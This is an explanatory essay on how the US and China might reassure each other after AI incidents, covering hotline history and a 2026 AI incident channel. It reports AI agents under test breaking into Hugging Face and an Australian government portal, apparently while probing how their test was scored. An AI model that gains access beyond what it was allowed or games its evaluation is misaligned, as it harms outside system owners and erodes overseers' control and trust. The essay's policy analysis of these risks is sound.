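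Attackers leave false trails in computer networks too, so a government that retaliates right away could hit the wrong country. Hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that contained traces of North Korean work. Investigators found that someone had planted the traces, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers.

### Proving that an intrusion was not an attack

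In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The article quotes researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if agents entered sensitive infrastructure in either country.

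The Hugging Face case shows how hard that would be. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, American officials could have honestly denied any American role on 16 July, then had to retract the denial four days later. Beijing might then have disbelieved everything else they told it.

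A denial is also weak evidence. If Beijing puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 20%, and Washington would deny attacking after every accident and after 95% of real attacks, a denial lowers Beijing's estimate only to 19%. Suppose Washington instead stops the agents within hours and hands over their instructions and a full record of what they did. It might do this after 80% of accidents, but after only 10% of real attacks, because the records would expose the plan. Beijing's estimate should then fall to about 3%.

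Chinese engineers could compare those records with the traces on their own network, so the records would be hard to fake in full. But the company would want to remove any parts that revealed how it trains its models or which weaknesses the agents had found. A government could use the excuse dishonestly, by giving agents a harmless-looking task that it expected to end in a break-in. That excuse becomes more believable as real accidents become more common.

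Searching for an order to attack would not settle the matter either. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI's test was scored. Nobody had ordered the break-in, so a spy in OpenAI's offices would have found no order, but a spy might also miss an order that did exist.

### What hotlines have achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours, and Khrushchev sent one by public radio because the diplomatic route was too slow. A direct teletype link opened in August 1963. The link was fragile at first, and a Finnish farmer once cut its cable with his plough.

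The best evidence that the hotline was useful comes from the 1967 war, because the messages are now public. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, that American aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Nasser. The message addressed the same problem that an AI intrusion would raise, by explaining a frightening movement before the other side could misread it. It was also easier to believe, because the aircraft did what Johnson had said they would.

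Most of the messages that week were attempts to manage the crisis, but Kosygin also used the hotline on 10 June to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Nobody can show that the superpowers would have clashed without the hotline. Governments have not published a full list of its uses, so historians cannot calculate how often it helped. Neither side is known to have used it in November 1983, when Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise was cover for an attack. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, and the two countries reportedly did not use their hotline.

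A hotline is also useful only if the other side answers. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001, Chinese leaders did not respond when American officials tried to reach them. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese leaders may stay silent to show anger, or because they need time to agree on an answer.

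Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up nuclear risk-reduction centres, whose staff exchange routine notices about missile tests and other military activity. By early 2023, the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START, the treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. A recipient can compare each notice with what its satellites and radars detect, so the sender builds a record of accuracy before a crisis starts. The treaty expired in February 2026, which removed one of the main reasons for exchanging notices.

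The number of notices shows that the system was used, but not that it prevented a war. Notices also have to get to the radar crews. Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket in January 1995, but the message did not get to the crews, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

Analysts, including christian.r in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), had proposed a hotline for AI before any intrusion made the news. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to establish one. The two official statements, shown side by side in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House refers to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Both governments also promised a dialogue on risks and benefits.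 They agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Early in November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day Bessent announced a different agreement between the presidents, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

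VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Ford's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) describes a narrower pledge from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

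According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the new understanding or which operations count as major. Outsiders could hardly check compliance, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds still counts as involved. The false alarm over the Chinese ship would also have satisfied the rule, since a human analyst sent the report and human officers acted on it.

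The incident channel is just as undefined. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, a break-in using AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. The choice of staff matters because a diplomat might be unable to explain a server log and an engineer might have no authority to give assurances. The two governments could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on what each would send within the first hours, such as the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agents used and confirmation that someone had stopped the agents.

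The governments may not have this information themselves. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have such laws, but bills in Congress have stalled. The accord that leading technology companies signed at the White House in September does not require them to notify regulators either. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

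China's government has more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin find that it divides responsibility among several ministries and agencies. Some of these lack technical staff, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's records. Lee and Hedlin want Washington to make testing compulsory and give outside auditors a clear mandate, and Beijing to combine its officials' authority with its researchers' expertise. Until something like this happens, an official who answers an urgent call from the other capital may first have to ask the company what its agents have done, and the company may not know.
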